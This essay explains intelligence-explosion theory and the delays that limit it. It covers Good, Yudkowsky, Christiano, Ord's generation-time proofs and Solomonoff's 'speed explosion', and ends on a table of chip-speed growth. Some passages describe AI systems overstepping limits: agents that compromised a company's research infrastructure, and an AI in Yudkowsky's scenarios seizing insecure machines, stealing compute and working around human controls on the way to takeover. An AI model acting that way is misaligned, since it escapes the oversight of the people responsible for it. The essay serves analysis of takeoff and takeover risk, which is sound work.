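# How fast can an AI intelligence explosion proceed, given testing, deployment and oversight delays?

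## What is an intelligence explosion, and where can delays enter?

An intelligence explosion is a rapid acceleration in the capability of artificial intelligence (AI) caused by AI systems doing the work of improving AI. The idea is about sixty years old, but it became a practical question once AI companies began using their own systems for parts of their research. If an AI system can do an AI researcher's job, its successor might arrive after a year, a month or a day. The timing depends partly on how quickly the AI can reason and write code, but the work may also have to wait for chips, experiments, safety tests, managers, regulators and users.

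### Good's argument

The classic statement of the idea is the mathematician I. J. Good's *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965), in which he defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that far surpasses all the intellectual activities of any human, however clever. Because designing machines is one of those activities, such a machine could design a better one, and Good concluded that "there would then unquestionably be an 'intelligence explosion'". He expected ultraintelligent machines to design all later ones, and thought it more probable than not that someone would build the first within the twentieth century.

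The weak point in Good's argument is the word "unquestionably". The philosopher Toby Ord points out in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (2026) that the argument relies on repetition, with one system building a second, which builds a third. In *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026), Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues give two reasons why this chain might peter out even if a machine can do everything Good asked of it. New ideas may get harder to find as the easy ones run out, or some other input, such as chips or data, may run short. In their account, progress keeps accelerating on its own only if a 1% improvement in AI algorithms, with no extra human researchers or chips, raises the rate of further improvement by more than 1%. They reserve "intelligence explosion" for the extreme case in which capability goes to infinity in finite time. Ord doubts that anyone in the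 field expects that to happen literally, and most of the debate concerns growth that is very fast but finite.

Good's argument also leaves out how long each step takes. If a machine designs its successor in an afternoon but building it takes three months, the successor can't start designing the next machine until those three months have passed.

### Recursive self-improvement, weak and strong

The process behind such an explosion is usually called recursive self-improvement, but people mean quite different things by the term. METR (2026), a non-profit that evaluates AI models, found that some writers apply it to any feedback in which AI's capabilities help improve AI. Others reserve it for feedback strong enough to keep the percentage growth rate rising, or for growth that needs no people.

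In the weak sense, which Ord adopts, AI helps build better AI, even if people still do almost all the work and the gains soon taper off. *When AI builds itself*, an essay by Anthropic, the company that makes Claude, uses the strong sense, in which an AI system designs and develops its own successor fully autonomously. Neither sense requires a single program that rewrites its own code. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) describes a process involving AI agents, people, automated graders and computers, in which each cycle's improvements add to the capacity for the next.

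Liu, Feng and colleagues (2026) stress in *What Improves, Who Drives It* that a system can keep getting better at its tasks without getting better at producing improvements. For example, an AI that builds nicer web pages every month but is no more useful to an AI researcher than it was a year ago is improving repeatedly but not recursively.

The speed of an intelligence explosion depends heavily on how much of the work is left to people. While researchers choose the experiments and read the results, their working hours partly limit progress. In the strong case, Anthropic expects the pace to depend entirely on compute (the supply of computing power) or on how fast AI systems find ways to use it more efficiently.

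Recursive self-improvement in the weak sense is already under way, and AI now writes most of the code at the leading companies. As of May 2026, Claude had written more than 80% of newly merged code at Anthropic. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) estimates that by mid-August, AI agents in its research organisation were doing 3.1 eight-hour days of work for every day of human labour. People at both companies still set the direction, and Anthropic concedes that lines of code are a poor measure of progress. Salvaggio's *Confronting the Limits of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) objects that code is an unusually favourable case, because a computer can check automatically whether a program works, and developers train models intensively on tasks of that kind. Skill at such tasks may not carry over to deciding what is worth researching. This seems right as a caution about the code figures,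 but it leaves open how much of AI research is checkable work.

### Models, training runs and compute

A modern AI model is a very large collection of numbers and a program that uses them to turn an input (such as a question) into an output (such as an answer). Developers produce the numbers through a training run rather than writing them by hand. During the run, thousands of specialised chips process an enormous amount of text and other data, adjusting the numbers slightly after each batch to improve the model's predictions. A large run can last weeks or months.

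Compute is the amount of calculation a developer can carry out, which depends on how many chips it has and how long they run. Developers need compute to train models, run experiments, and operate finished models (inference). An automated AI researcher is a finished model, so a company that wants to run more of them needs more chips for inference, and may have to take those chips from the experiments the researchers would run.

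A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule, which lets developers compare models. SWE-bench, for example, gives a model the code of a real program and a real bug report, then checks the model's fix against the program's own tests. Anthropic notes that scores rose from low single digits to near the maximum in two years.

An AI agent is a model that acts over many steps instead of only answering. Liu and colleagues describe it as a model plus a harness, the surrounding software that supplies tools, memory and a workflow. For example, an agent asked to speed up a program can edit the code, run it, time it, and try again for hours without a person's help.

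### One round of development

In a round of development, an AI system helps produce a better one, which then helps produce the next. Companies overlap the stages and repeat some of them, but a typical round for a large model goes roughly as follows.

An improvement to an AI model starts with an **idea**, such as a change to its architecture or a new kind of training data. AI can generate ideas in seconds, so the delay comes from choosing among them. Anthropic reports having far more ideas, tools and initiatives than its staff can pursue. At OpenAI, very little of what coding agents write is high-level planning, and people decide which results to follow up. Companies impose this delay themselves and could shorten it by letting an AI choose, if they trusted its judgement.

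Researchers then run **small experiments**, since testing every idea at full size would cost too much. An agent may write the code in minutes, but the chips still need time to run it. Experiments cannot always run in parallel, because one result often determines what to try next. The delay depends on compute and, ultimately, on physical limits, although better software can reduce the compute an experiment needs. Anthropic gives each new Claude model code that trains a small AI model and asks it to make the code as fast as possible while still passing the correctness checks. The average speed-up rose from about 3 times in May 2025 to about 52 times in April 2026. Anthropic warns against treating these as gains in real training, because the result depends heavily on how much room for improvement the starting code left.

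The ideas that survive go into a **large training run**. The main constraint here is the supply of chips, which in turn depends on money, electricity and chip factories. Adding chips shortens a run only up to a point, because each update to the model's parameters starts from the result of the previous one.

**Further training** turns the raw model into something that follows instructions and carries out tasks. Much of it is reinforcement learning: the model attempts a task, a grader scores the attempt, and the training strengthens whatever led to high scores. Long tasks take time to attempt, and somebody has to build them. AI already helps build them. *When AI Builds AI* (Toner, Beers and colleagues, 2026), a report on a July 2025 workshop, mentions an employee of a leading company who was using internal AI tools to generate around a thousand new practice environments.

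A company can also halt this stage deliberately. In July 2026 OpenAI discovered that AI agents had compromised its research infrastructure, and it paused reinforcement learning on its latest models intended for release for two weeks while it tightened security. In August it placed further restrictions on its Astra class of models. Use of chips for Astra fell by 59% in the following week, but increased work on other models offset about 85% of the drop. Restricting one class of models may therefore delay that class substantially while the rest of the company's research continues.

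The developer then moves to **testing**, to find out what the model can do and whether it behaves safely. Testing takes compute, staff and calendar time. Companies now largely decide how much of each to use, but a government could set a minimum. Ord lists several possible laws or company rules, including a cap on how much capability may rise in a month, mandatory pauses at set capability levels, and bans on certain approaches.

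**Internal use** begins when the developer's staff and agents start using the model, which Toner and colleagues found often happens before the public gets access. This completes the feedback loop, because the new model can start work on its successor before anyone outside the company has seen it.

**Public release** may wait for further safety work, enough chips to serve customers, or a government's consent. **Feedback from users** then arrives only as fast as people and businesses try the model. A delay at either stage slows the next round only to the extent that the developer needs what outsiders provide, such as revenue to buy more chips or data on how the model performs in jobs that laboratories can't imitate well.

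A round's generation time is the calendar time it takes. Ord borrows the term from the study of populations, epidemics and nuclear chain reactions, and shows that growth towards infinity would require this time to shrink towards zero. Some rounds can skip stages. An agent might improve its own harness without a training run, whereas a better chip design has to be manufactured. None of the feedback loops Ord considers is instant, and many could take months or years.

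Speeding up one stage also tends to make another the bottleneck. Suppose a round takes 100 days, with 50 for writing code and 50 for training. If AI writes the code ten times as fast, the round still takes 55 days, and even if it wrote the code instantly, the round would take 50. Computer scientists call this limit Amdahl's law. Anthropic has already run into it, with human code review becoming a bottleneck as the volume of new code grew.

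### Capability, spread and takeover

People discussing how fast an intelligence explosion could go often confuse how quickly AI becomes more capable, how quickly it spreads through society, and how quickly it could take control.

Growth in capability depends on the rounds of development, and much of it could happen inside a few companies. The experts at the July 2025 workshop disagreed widely about how this growth is likely to proceed. On one view, AI takes over an ever larger share of research and multiplies productivity by ten, then a hundred, then a thousand. Toner and colleagues also describe less dramatic alternatives. Each gain may produce too little further progress to keep the process going, a few tasks that AI cannot do may hold up everything else, or progress may keep creating new kinds of work for people. They doubt that early evidence will settle the matter, because people who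 expect fast progress can treat any bottleneck as temporary, while those who expect slow progress can say that AI has so far automated only the easy part.

Different delays slow the spread of AI through society. Anthropic observes that more intelligence cannot reveal what a drug does over decades of use, or hold an election before the date a constitution sets. Toner and colleagues add two technical uncertainties: how much data an AI system needs to learn an unfamiliar job, and how much a field depends on trial and error in the real world. If systems that excel at AI research turn out to be narrow specialists, their effects outside AI companies would lag behind those inside, and governments would have some time to respond.

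A takeover means that AI systems gain control that people cannot reverse. Its speed would depend on what the systems can already do, what they have access to, and how soon people notice and act. AI would not first have to spread through the whole economy. Toner and colleagues consider it possible that research accelerates enormously in secret, with few visible effects until the resulting systems begin operating outside the company. A takeover would not require an explosion, since slower progress could eventually produce a system capable of taking over. Rapid progress also need not end in a takeover if the systems are not inclined to attempt it or their developers can contain them. But Ord gives reasons to think that explosions and takeovers are linked. Recursive self-improvement would probably make capabilities advance faster than safety research and society's ability to respond, and it could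 let a single AI with harmful goals corrupt every system that comes after it.

A given delay may affect only one of these speeds. If a government delays a model's public release by three months, the model spreads through society more slowly, but its developer can still use it to build the next one. A three-month ban on internal use would delay the next model without reducing the finished model's capabilities.

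## How do real AI systems differ from the fast optimisers of early theory?

The best-known early arguments for a very fast intelligence explosion involved a single program that understood its own code and could rewrite it. Such a program could improve itself without waiting for a training run or consulting anyone, so a round of development might take minutes.

### The case for weeks or less

In a 2008 book chapter, Eliezer Yudkowsky of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute described a scenario in which self-improvement passes a critical point and then reaches superintelligence (an intellect far beyond any human's) in "weeks or less". Luuk (2026), in *AI Governance Should Prioritize Control and Knowledge Boundaries Over Limiting Intelligence*, treats that line as representative of the fast-explosion view. In *Superintelligence* (2014), the philosopher Nick Bostrom allowed for a wider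 range of speeds for the "takeoff" from human-level AI to superintelligence. According to *Superintelligence 6*, a reading-group guide to the book, a slow takeoff takes decades or centuries, a moderate one months or years, and a fast one minutes to days. Bostrom expressed the speed as the effort going into improving the system divided by the difficulty of improving it. Growth speeds up sharply if the AI supplies more and more of the effort itself and the difficulty doesn't rise to match.

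Yudkowsky's central argument in *Hard Takeoff* (2008) is about compounding. He compares a fixed investment with one whose proceeds are reinvested. If researchers of constant ability improve a system, its capability y might grow linearly, y = mt. If the system improves itself, its growth rate depends on its current capability, dy/dt = my, and it grows exponentially. Yudkowsky expected real AI to follow neither equation neatly. Either each improvement would yield too little to produce the next and progress would peter out, or it would yield more than enough and the AI would "go FOOM". He thought a gentle rise over years was unlikely because it would need returns that diminish at just the right rate.

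One reader objected that the equation has no such knife edge, since m can take any value and a small m gives slow, steady growth. That is true of the equation. Yudkowsky told another sceptic that human timescales are a narrow band of the possible ones, so an AI would probably be too slow to matter or too fast to follow. The sceptic answered that people do all the improving at the start, which keeps the process on a human timescale for what could be many years.

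Yudkowsky returned to the problem five years later in *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics* (2013). He starts from the first nuclear reactor, which Enrico Fermi's team built in Chicago in 1942. A splitting uranium atom releases neutrons, which can split other atoms. In this reactor each neutron led on average to 1.0006 new ones, so the reaction grew. But about 0.6% of the neutrons came out late, from the decay of fission products, and without them the average would have fallen below one. Growth therefore depended on the late neutrons, and the reaction took two minutes to double. If the immediate neutrons alone had produced that average of 1.0006, it would have doubled every tenth of a second.

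Yudkowsky asks whether an AI that reinvests in its own intelligence would produce a "fizzle", a "combustion" or an explosion. It fizzles if the returns are insufficient. If they are slightly more than sufficient, the result is a combustion, in which growth speeds up gradually across the economy. In the explosion scenario, the AI rewrites its software and buys or steals more computing power, neither of which requires a new chip factory. By the time those gains run out, it can predict how proteins fold. It then emails DNA sequences to laboratories that deliver within 72 hours, and uses the resulting proteins to build molecular factories and, eventually, much faster computers.

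One reason early writers thought a machine could do this quickly was the speed of electronics. Bostrom's list of digital advantages, which appears in AI Impacts' *Sources of advantage for digital agents over biological agents*, puts the peak rate of a neuron at about 200 signals a second and that of a microprocessor at about 2 billion cycles a second. If Anyone Builds It's *How smart could a superintelligence get?* gives a later version of the argument. It assumes that doing the work of one neural signal takes a thousand transistor operations, and concludes that an AI could still think 10,000 times faster than a person. It presents this as an illustration of what physics permits, not an estimate of how many operations a simulated neuron would need.

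Digital minds would also be easy to copy, whereas every human scientist needs years of schooling. And a program can inspect and edit its own source code, which people can't do with their neurons.

Finally, early writers thought the world had far more computing hardware than AI researchers knew how to use, a surplus often called a hardware overhang. *Hard Takeoff* describes an AI on a thousand processors that would need fifty years to make its planned changes, so it takes over poorly secured machines across the internet. Even if 10,000 times the computing power made it only ten times as fast, the fifty years would shrink to five, and every later improvement would run on the larger pool of machines. Yudkowsky contrasts the fivefold growth of hominid brains over five million years with an AI that spreads onto 5,000 times as much hardware in five minutes.

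### The early replies, and the record to 2026

Eliezer Yudkowsky and the economist Robin Hanson debated this in a series of blog posts in 2008. Hanson also expected very fast growth, with the world economy doubling every month to every year once machines could do human work, but he disagreed about where it would come from. In Yudkowsky's summary, which Hanson had not confirmed, a single AI would be insignificant beside an economy of seven billion people and would contribute at most a tiny fraction of progress in computer science. On this view, AI would speed up growth everywhere at once, and people would have some chance to react.

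Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher, made a related argument in his 2018 essay *Takeoff Speeds*. He argued that before anyone builds an AI that can transform the world, someone will probably build a slightly worse one that is already very useful. He therefore expected world output to double over some four-year period before it first doubled within a single year. This is "slow" only by comparison, since CeSIA's *Takeoff*, a chapter of an AI safety textbook, reports that he described it as like the Industrial Revolution but "10x-100x faster". According to Astral Codex Ten's *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds*, a slow takeoff gives warning, with time to test AI systems slightly below human level and to involve governments, while a sudden one could arrive when the conventional view was still that powerful AI was far off.

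In his 2017 essay *The Implausibility of Intelligence Explosion*, AI researcher François Chollet argued that a mind's abilities depend on its body, its surroundings and the culture it learns from, so a better brain alone would not bring a proportional gain. He also pointed out that science already improves itself, since discoveries lead to better tools for making discoveries, yet progress has stayed roughly steady while the number of scientists has soared. Yudkowsky largely accepts these facts about science, and thinks an extra decade helps a field far more than extra people do. But he mostly attributes this to human institutions and the slowness of speech, limits that a single AI spread over more hardware might avoid. If Chollet is right that the obstacle lies in the problems themselves, AI will face it too.

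By late 2026, events have fitted Christiano's account of the approach better than Yudkowsky's. Developers have released a long series of models, each somewhat better than the last, and people have used them along the way. No program has gone from obscurity to superintelligence by editing itself. The hardware surplus has also largely gone, as readers discussing Bostrom's book in the comments on *Superintelligence 6* predicted. They asked why developers wouldn't already be using lots of chips if chips were cheap and helpful, and why an AI that could read at enormous speed wouldn't have read most of the internet before reaching human level. Developers now train on vast amounts of internet text and compete hard for chips.

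The sceptics were not right about everything, though. Hanson pictured improvement spread across the whole economy, but a small number of companies train the leading models, and their own AI systems write most of their code. Chollet was right that AI would need human culture to learn from, but a model can absorb an enormous written record of it in one training run, and developers can then copy the trained model.

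Neither of the main forecasts has been decisively tested. World output has not yet doubled in four years or in one, and Yudkowsky has since replied to Christiano that growth might stay near 5% a year until a takeover. In *Hard Takeoff*, Yudkowsky expected the real explosion only once an AI could do AI theory as researchers do, well enough to rewrite the standard textbook. AI hasn't reached that point, since people still set the direction of research at the leading companies, so the years of gradual progress so far don't show that later progress would also be gradual.

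### What the idealised optimiser leaves out

The shortest forecasts depend on something close to an idealised optimiser that thinks instantly and can replace experiments with simulation, in a world where no other agent matters and nobody responds. Yudkowsky didn't assume quite such an optimiser, because his AI still had to wait for physical processes. In a footnote to his 2013 paper, an AI that took over the world in four days complains about waiting 20,000 subjective years for its proteins to arrive. An early definition in LessWrong Wiki's *AI takeoff* also allows for a takeoff lasting years or decades if the AI has to learn from events in real time.

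Current agents' thinking is far from instantaneous. In each turn, the model writes a command, its harness runs the command, and the model reads the result before writing more. Each word takes billions of calculations and depends on the words before it, so a chip's clock speed is a poor guide to how fast a model reasons. If the command starts an overnight training job, that line of work stops until the job finishes.

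Agents also make mistakes, and these add up over a long task. Liang (2026) calculates in *The Novelty Bottleneck* that an agent that gets each step right 99% of the time has only a 37% chance of completing a hundred steps without an error. At 95% per step, the chance is 0.6%, and someone would have to check the work about every four steps to keep each stretch 80% reliable. These figures are too pessimistic for work such as programming, where an agent can run tests and fix its own errors, but running the tests also takes time.

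How far simulation and reasoning can replace experiments is more contested. Luuk models an agent that makes discoveries by testing one hypothesis at a time. Greater intelligence helps it pick better hypotheses, but each test takes the same time whoever picks it. With probability β the agent goes straight to the best productive hypothesis. Otherwise it picks at random, and succeeds with probability r, the share of hypotheses that are productive. The chance of success at each step is therefore

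β + (1 − β)r

An agent with β = 1 always succeeds. If a tenth of the hypotheses are productive, it makes discoveries about five times as fast as an agent with β = 0.1. It can never be more than ten times as fast, however rare productive hypotheses become. In Luuk's simulations, even the perfect agent needed 902 units of time to finish when each test took 100 units, compared with 9.4 units when each test took one.

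This ceiling follows from Luuk's assumptions, but a cleverer researcher can also invent a quicker test, learn more from each result, or find the answer in existing data. Yudkowsky imagines a fast-thinking civilisation in a box with a slow internet connection, drawing every inference it can from the data it has and looking for faster ways to act. He also thought that if protein structure prediction turned out to be a purely cognitive problem, molecular nanotechnology would be liable to follow very soon. Google DeepMind's AlphaFold has since largely solved that problem for natural proteins, and nanotechnology has not followed. This is weak evidence against his scenario, because AlphaFold is a narrow tool rather than the superintelligence he had in mind. But AlphaFold learned from structures that laboratories had spent decades measuring, so its success hardly suggests that thought alone was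 enough.

Luuk accepts that purely digital work allows much faster trial and error. Experiments in AI research run on computers, but large ones can still take weeks.

Of the early ideas, the picture of one agent rewriting itself fits today's systems least well. In 2008 a commenter on *Hard Takeoff* suggested that the code of a working AI would be small and already well optimised, while the "mind" would be a huge number of learned coefficients, as in a neural network. Today's models are much like this. An agent can read the program that runs it, but that program contains little of what the model has learned, and nobody, including the model, can simply read through the learned numbers and correct them. An agent can improve the training code, the data or its own harness, but to turn better training methods into a better model, the developer normally has to do more training, often of a separate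 successor.

Another commenter on the same post argued that it makes no difference whether an AI improves itself or writes a better AI, because the result is the same. That seems right about whether the process can continue, but the timing is very different, because a successor has to be trained first, while an edit to a program can take effect at once. An AI with goals of its own might also hesitate to build a successor, since it would have to make sure that the successor shared them.

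Yudkowsky noted that the uranium bricks in a reactor don't push a control rod back out, whereas an AI might work around whatever people put in its way. But people react too, as OpenAI did when it paused training after its July 2026 security breach. Luuk's simulations suggest that required approvals slow the most capable agents disproportionately. Adding ten approvals to a digital task cut a superintelligent agent's speed advantage over an ordinary one from 8.6 times to 2.8 times, because the better agent wasted so little time that waiting for approval took up most of its total. This assumes that the agent can't get around the approvals. Yudkowsky thought it mattered most when an AI would start to act faster than governments can react, which takes weeks or months, and then faster than individuals can, which takes seconds or minutes.

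### Why a million copies are not a million times faster

A developer that has trained one capable AI researcher can run many copies of it. The copies can make a lot of progress at once on separate problems, but they help much less when each discovery depends on the last. Yudkowsky calls this constraint "serial causal depth" and argues that nobody could have invented the jet plane at the same time as the internal combustion engine. He also observes that Intel did not hire twice as many researchers and bring out new generations of chips twice as fast.

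Yudkowsky's other example is a 1999 chess game in which Garry Kasparov played a team of more than 50,000 people, with about 5,000 voting on a typical move. The team played far better than its best individual members but lost after four months. AI copies should cooperate better than the team did, since they can share skills directly. Yudkowsky later gave the example less weight after learning that Kasparov had been reading the team's discussions.

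Liang's "novelty bottleneck" is an attempt to put this kind of limit into a model. A person directs AI agents through a task made up of E decisions. The agents can guess what the person wants in the routine decisions but not in a fraction ν (the Greek letter nu) that are novel. The person has to specify the novel decisions, check the output, correct mistakes and divide up the work, and Liang assumes that each of these jobs grows in proportion to the size of the task. Total human effort H is then

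H = (ν + c_v + c_c + c_d) × E

where the three c terms are the costs per decision of verifying, correcting and decomposing (dividing up) the work. Better agents shrink the part in brackets, but unless it reaches zero, a task twice as large still takes twice the effort. In one of Liang's simulations, agents that could infer 99% of what the person wanted cut human effort by about 94%, and most of what remained was checking. Liang admits that the straight-line result is "essentially bookkeeping", since it follows from the assumptions.

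The model resembles Amdahl's law, with agents in place of processors. If 90% of scientific work is routine and 10% is a chain of new insights, unlimited agents working on the routine part can make the whole at most ten times faster.

Liang applies the same reasoning to recursive self-improvement by letting H stand for the serial thinking of the AI or of the people overseeing it. This is the weakest step in the paper. The equation measures total effort, but a task can take a lot of effort without having to be done in sequence. In Liang's model of teams, for example, calendar time grows only with the square root of a task's size when people divide the work optimally. Also, ν measures what an agent can't guess about a person's wishes, which has little to do with whether one new AI architecture must be developed before another. It may well be true that each insight depends on earlier ones, but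 the support for this comes from the history of science and technology rather than from the model.

The model also depends on agents not learning during a task, which Liang expects to be the first assumption to fail. If an agent learned the person's intentions as it worked, so that fewer and fewer decisions were novel, the effort of specifying those intentions would grow only with the logarithm of the task's size. Automatic checking also helps, though knowing whether an answer is correct doesn't tell the agent what the person wanted.

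Faster thought can compress a chain of insights in a way that extra copies cannot. Liang gives the example of an AI that thinks 100 times as fast as a researcher, which could get through a year of step-by-step reasoning in less than four days. The process is fast by the calendar, but from the AI's side it is still a year of work, with dead ends and results that have to come in order. Waiting looks worse from that side too. At the same speed, a ten-hour training job lasts as long as six weeks of round-the-clock thinking. (None of this requires the AI to experience time. "Subjective" time here is just the amount of sequential thinking the system could do in a given period.)

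Liang finds it reassuring that new capabilities would have to come one after another, because the earlier ones would serve as warning signs. But people would have to notice those signs at human speed. A safety committee that met weekly to oversee the AI in this example would have nearly two years of its reasoning to review at each meeting.

### What survives of the original argument

The modern case for an explosion relies on automated researchers and doesn't need a program that rewrites itself. In *From AGI to Superintelligence*, a chapter of *Situational Awareness* (2024), Leopold Aschenbrenner imagines a leading AI company replacing a few hundred researchers with more than 100,000 times as many automated ones, soon working at ten or more times human speed. They would only have to speed up the existing trend in algorithms, which he puts at about a threefold gain in efficiency each year.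 He thinks they could fit a decade of that progress, roughly a 100,000-fold gain, into a year or less. That timescale falls in Bostrom's moderate range.

Aschenbrenner keeps two of the early arguments, speed and copying, and both still look strong. The argument from surplus hardware applies in a weaker form, because developers have no great store of idle chips. But CeSIA notes that if enough hardware exists to run many powerful systems, many more could quickly follow the first. The compounding argument also still applies, since better AI can help make better AI, but how strongly it does so is an empirical question that the early arguments could not settle.

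For a takeoff in days or weeks, either AI would have to find very large gains that need no long training run, or training and experiments would have to become much shorter. Yudkowsky wrote in 2013 that the slow construction of new sensors and tools might slow an intelligence explosion, as delayed neutrons slowed the chain reaction in Fermi's nuclear pile. He expected a capable AI to work on whichever stage was holding it back, but conceded that the result might still not be fast. Fermi could predict roughly when the reaction would sustain itself, and he pulled out the last control rod a little at a time. Yudkowsky doubted that anyone could make a comparably exact calculation for AI.

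## Can growth run away if every round of improvement takes time?

Ord shows that AI capability can't go to infinity by a particular date if every round of development takes at least some minimum time. In the best-known equations for an intelligence explosion it can, because those equations leave out the time each round takes.

### Growth without any waiting

The usual starting point is the equation

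dA/dt = kA^r

Here A is capability, dA/dt is the rate at which it is rising, and k is a constant. The growth exponent r measures how strongly present capability feeds into further growth. If r = 0, capability has no effect on the rate of progress and grows in a straight line. If r = 1, doubling capability doubles the rate of progress, and growth is exponential. For values in between, growth speeds up but falls behind any exponential in the end. (The value of r for real AI research depends on things like how quickly ideas get harder to find.)

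When r is greater than 1, capability in this model becomes infinite in a finite time. Suppose that r = 2, k = 1 and capability starts at 1, so that dA/dt = A², with time in years. The first doubling, from 1 to 2, takes half a year, and each later doubling takes half as long as the one before. These times add up to one year, so capability doubles infinitely many times before the year is out. The exact solution is A = 1/(1 − t), which equals 2 after six months, 10 after nine-tenths of a year, and goes to infinity as t approaches 1. Mathematicians call such a point a singularity, and Ord uses the term "singular growth" for growth that heads towards one.

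The same happens for every r above 1, since each doubling takes a fixed fraction of the time the last one took. At r = 1.1 the fraction is about 93%, so the times shrink slowly, but their total is still finite. *Simple Equations for Vinge's Technological Singularity* (Moravec, 1999), by the roboticist Hans Moravec, models computers that create the knowledge needed to speed up computers. He found that growth is exponential if computing power rises in proportion to knowledge, but singular if it rises with the square of knowledge. He had expected no singularity for exponents between 1 and 2, but *SIMPLER Equations for Vinge's Technological Singularity* (Moravec, 2003) showed that any exponent above 1 is enough. With r = 1.01 the singularity comes at t = 100, compared with t = 1 for r = 2.

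Such curves can fit real data well and still fail. In 1960, three researchers fitted a curve of the r = 2 kind to two thousand years of world population and found that it reached infinity on Friday, 13 November 2026 (Li, Gao and colleagues, 2026, *The Singularity Has a Distribution*). That date has now passed, and population growth has been slowing since the late 1960s. Ord thinks the equations can be useful despite this sort of failure. Exponential growth also stops eventually, but it still describes the early part of many processes well. A singular model could likewise be accurate over a huge range of capability before it broke down.

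Growth can also be super-exponential without reaching a singularity, a date at which capability becomes infinite. Suppose the first doubling takes a year, the second half a year, the third a third of a year, and the fourth a quarter. The percentage growth rate keeps rising, but the total time has no limit, because 1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + 1/4 + … eventually passes any number, so capability never becomes infinite. The equation dA/dt = A log(A) produces growth of this type. Its solution is a double exponential, in which the logarithm of capability grows exponentially. Moravec also found a version of this equation in 2003, and noticed that squaring the logarithm was enough to bring the singularity back.

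Only a very narrow range of continuous equations produces growth that is faster than exponential but doesn't reach infinity in a finite time. Ord says he would have considered such growth little more than an interesting footnote if he hadn't also looked at how long each round of improvement takes.

### Counting in rounds

In all of these equations, a gain starts contributing to further growth the instant it exists. A real improvement to an AI model contributes nothing until someone has built it into a system and put the system to work. To represent this, Ord replaces the smooth curve with a staircase:

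A(n+1) = A(n) + f(A(n))

A(n) is capability after n rounds, and f(A(n)) is the amount that the next round adds. To compare this with the earlier example, suppose that each round lasts a year and adds the square of current capability, so f(A) = A². Starting from 1, capability after each year is

1, 2, 6, 42, 1,806, …

After one year, the continuous equation has reached infinity, while the yearly version has reached only 2. The yearly version still grows fast. Capability passes three million in the fifth year, and after ten years it is a number with 209 digits. But it never becomes infinite, because only a finite number of rounds can finish by any given date, and each adds a finite amount.

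Shorter rounds bring the staircase closer to the continuous curve, but capability still stays finite. If the rounds last a month and each adds a twelfth of A², capability is 6.9 after twelve months and nearly six million after eighteen. Rounds of a day or a second would follow the curve for longer. If no round can be shorter than some minimum, the number of rounds completed by any date is at most the time elapsed divided by that minimum, so capability on that date is finite. This is true however fast f grows, even if each round raises capability from A to 2^A.

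In the equation dA/dt = kA^r, all super-exponential growth is singular, meaning that A becomes infinite in finite time. If each round of improvement takes a fixed amount of time, A can still grow super-exponentially but always stays finite, so growth of this kind goes from a narrow exception to the normal case.

Ord suggests a smooth equation in which the growth rate today depends on capability a fixed time ago, and notes that this can't produce a singularity either. Li and colleagues find that, in a model of this kind, the logarithm of capability is eventually multiplied by a constant factor every time the delay passes (about 1.4 with their illustrative values). This is double-exponential growth, so growth can still be extremely fast when a delay rules out a singularity.

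Generation time is easily confused with doubling time, which forecasters quote more often. In the yearly example, capability in the fifth year rises from 1,806 to about 3.3 million, which is nearly eleven doublings, or one every 34 days on average. The doubling time keeps falling towards zero in later years, though every round still takes a full year. Ord points out that a doubling time falling to zero indicates super-exponential growth, but only the generation time can show whether growth is singular.

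### What a singularity requires

If rounds get shorter as AI improves, a singularity becomes possible again, but only if they shorten fast enough. Ord proves that capability reaches infinity at a finite date if and only if capability grows without bound and the generation times of infinitely many rounds add up to a finite total.

Growth reaches a singularity, meaning that capability passes every level before some fixed date, if and only if the generation times add up to a finite total and capability grows without bound. If the total is four years, for example, every one of the infinitely many rounds is over before year four. When capability grows without bound, some round takes it past any given level, so it passes every level before year four. If the total is infinite, only finitely many rounds fit in before any date, and capability is finite on that date. If capability has an upper bound,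 even infinitely many rounds can't take it past the bound.

Neither condition can make up for a shortfall in the other, as two of Ord's examples show. In the first, the generation time shrinks as 1, 1/2, 1/3, 1/4 and so on, while each round multiplies capability by 2 to the power of its current value. If the first round takes a year and capability starts at 1, then after 25 months capability is a number with 620 digits. But there is no singularity, because the generation times add up to infinity. In the second, the generation time shrinks very slightly faster (round n takes 1/n^1.01 years), but round n adds only 1/n to capability. This process reaches a singularity after about 100 years, although capability rises by only about 69 units in the first half of that time.

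For the next few years, the process without a singularity is clearly the greater concern. The theorem shows where growth goes if it continues forever, not how fast it is at any point along the way. It also shows that singular growth depends almost entirely on shortening the rounds. The growth rate is the gain from each round divided by the time the round takes, and for that rate to become infinite by a finite date, the time per round has to approach zero. The gain need not increase, and could stay at one unit per round.

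### Solomonoff's faster and faster researchers

The best-known route to a singularity shortens the rounds. Ray Solomonoff described it in *The time scale of artificial intelligence* (1985). He observed that the cost of computing halved about every four years, and reasoned that it would halve every two years once artificial research capacity matched that of all human computer scientists. Cheaper computing would pay for more artificial researchers, who would bring the cost down faster still.

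Solomonoff's equations reach infinity sooner if people spend more. If a year's budget at the starting price could buy as much capacity as all human computer scientists together, it takes about four and a half years. With a tenth of that budget it takes about 11 years, and with a hundredth about 21. Solomonoff took the infinity as a sign that the equations break down near that point. He thought hundredfold growth over the 11 years was very likely, and that this would be enough to give humanity a century's worth of inventions in a single year.

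Ord uses a simpler version. AI researchers run on the same chips they are working to improve, and the first doubling of chip speed takes them two years. They now think twice as fast, so the second doubling takes one year, the third six months, and the fourth three months. The total is

2 + 1 + 1/2 + 1/4 + … = 4

so chip speed reaches infinity at year 4. Chalmers (2010), in *The Singularity*, calls this a "speed explosion" and quotes the same series of dates from an article that Yudkowsky wrote in 1996. The philosopher adds that the laws of physics would stop the series at some point, though perhaps far beyond the speed of human thought.

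The series depends on everything getting faster together. A later version by Yudkowsky, *Sustained Strong Recursion* (2008), makes this explicit. He imagines a civilisation that runs on its own chips and has robot arms and sensors that speed up at the same rate as its researchers. If the researchers ran 32 times as fast as people, what would otherwise be a ten-year pause in chip progress would be over in less than four months. Yudkowsky said this was not realistic. An actual chip factory doesn't etch silicon faster because its engineers think faster.

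Suppose, then, that no doubling can take less than three months, because making and installing the new chips takes that long.

| Time from start | Chip speed with no minimum | Chip speed with a three-month minimum |
|---|---|---|
| 2 years | 2 | 2 |
| 3 years | 4 | 4 |
| 3 years 6 months | 8 | 8 |
| 3 years 9 months | 16 | 16 |
| 4 years | infinite | 32 |
| 5 years | – | 512 |
| 6 years | – | 8,192 |

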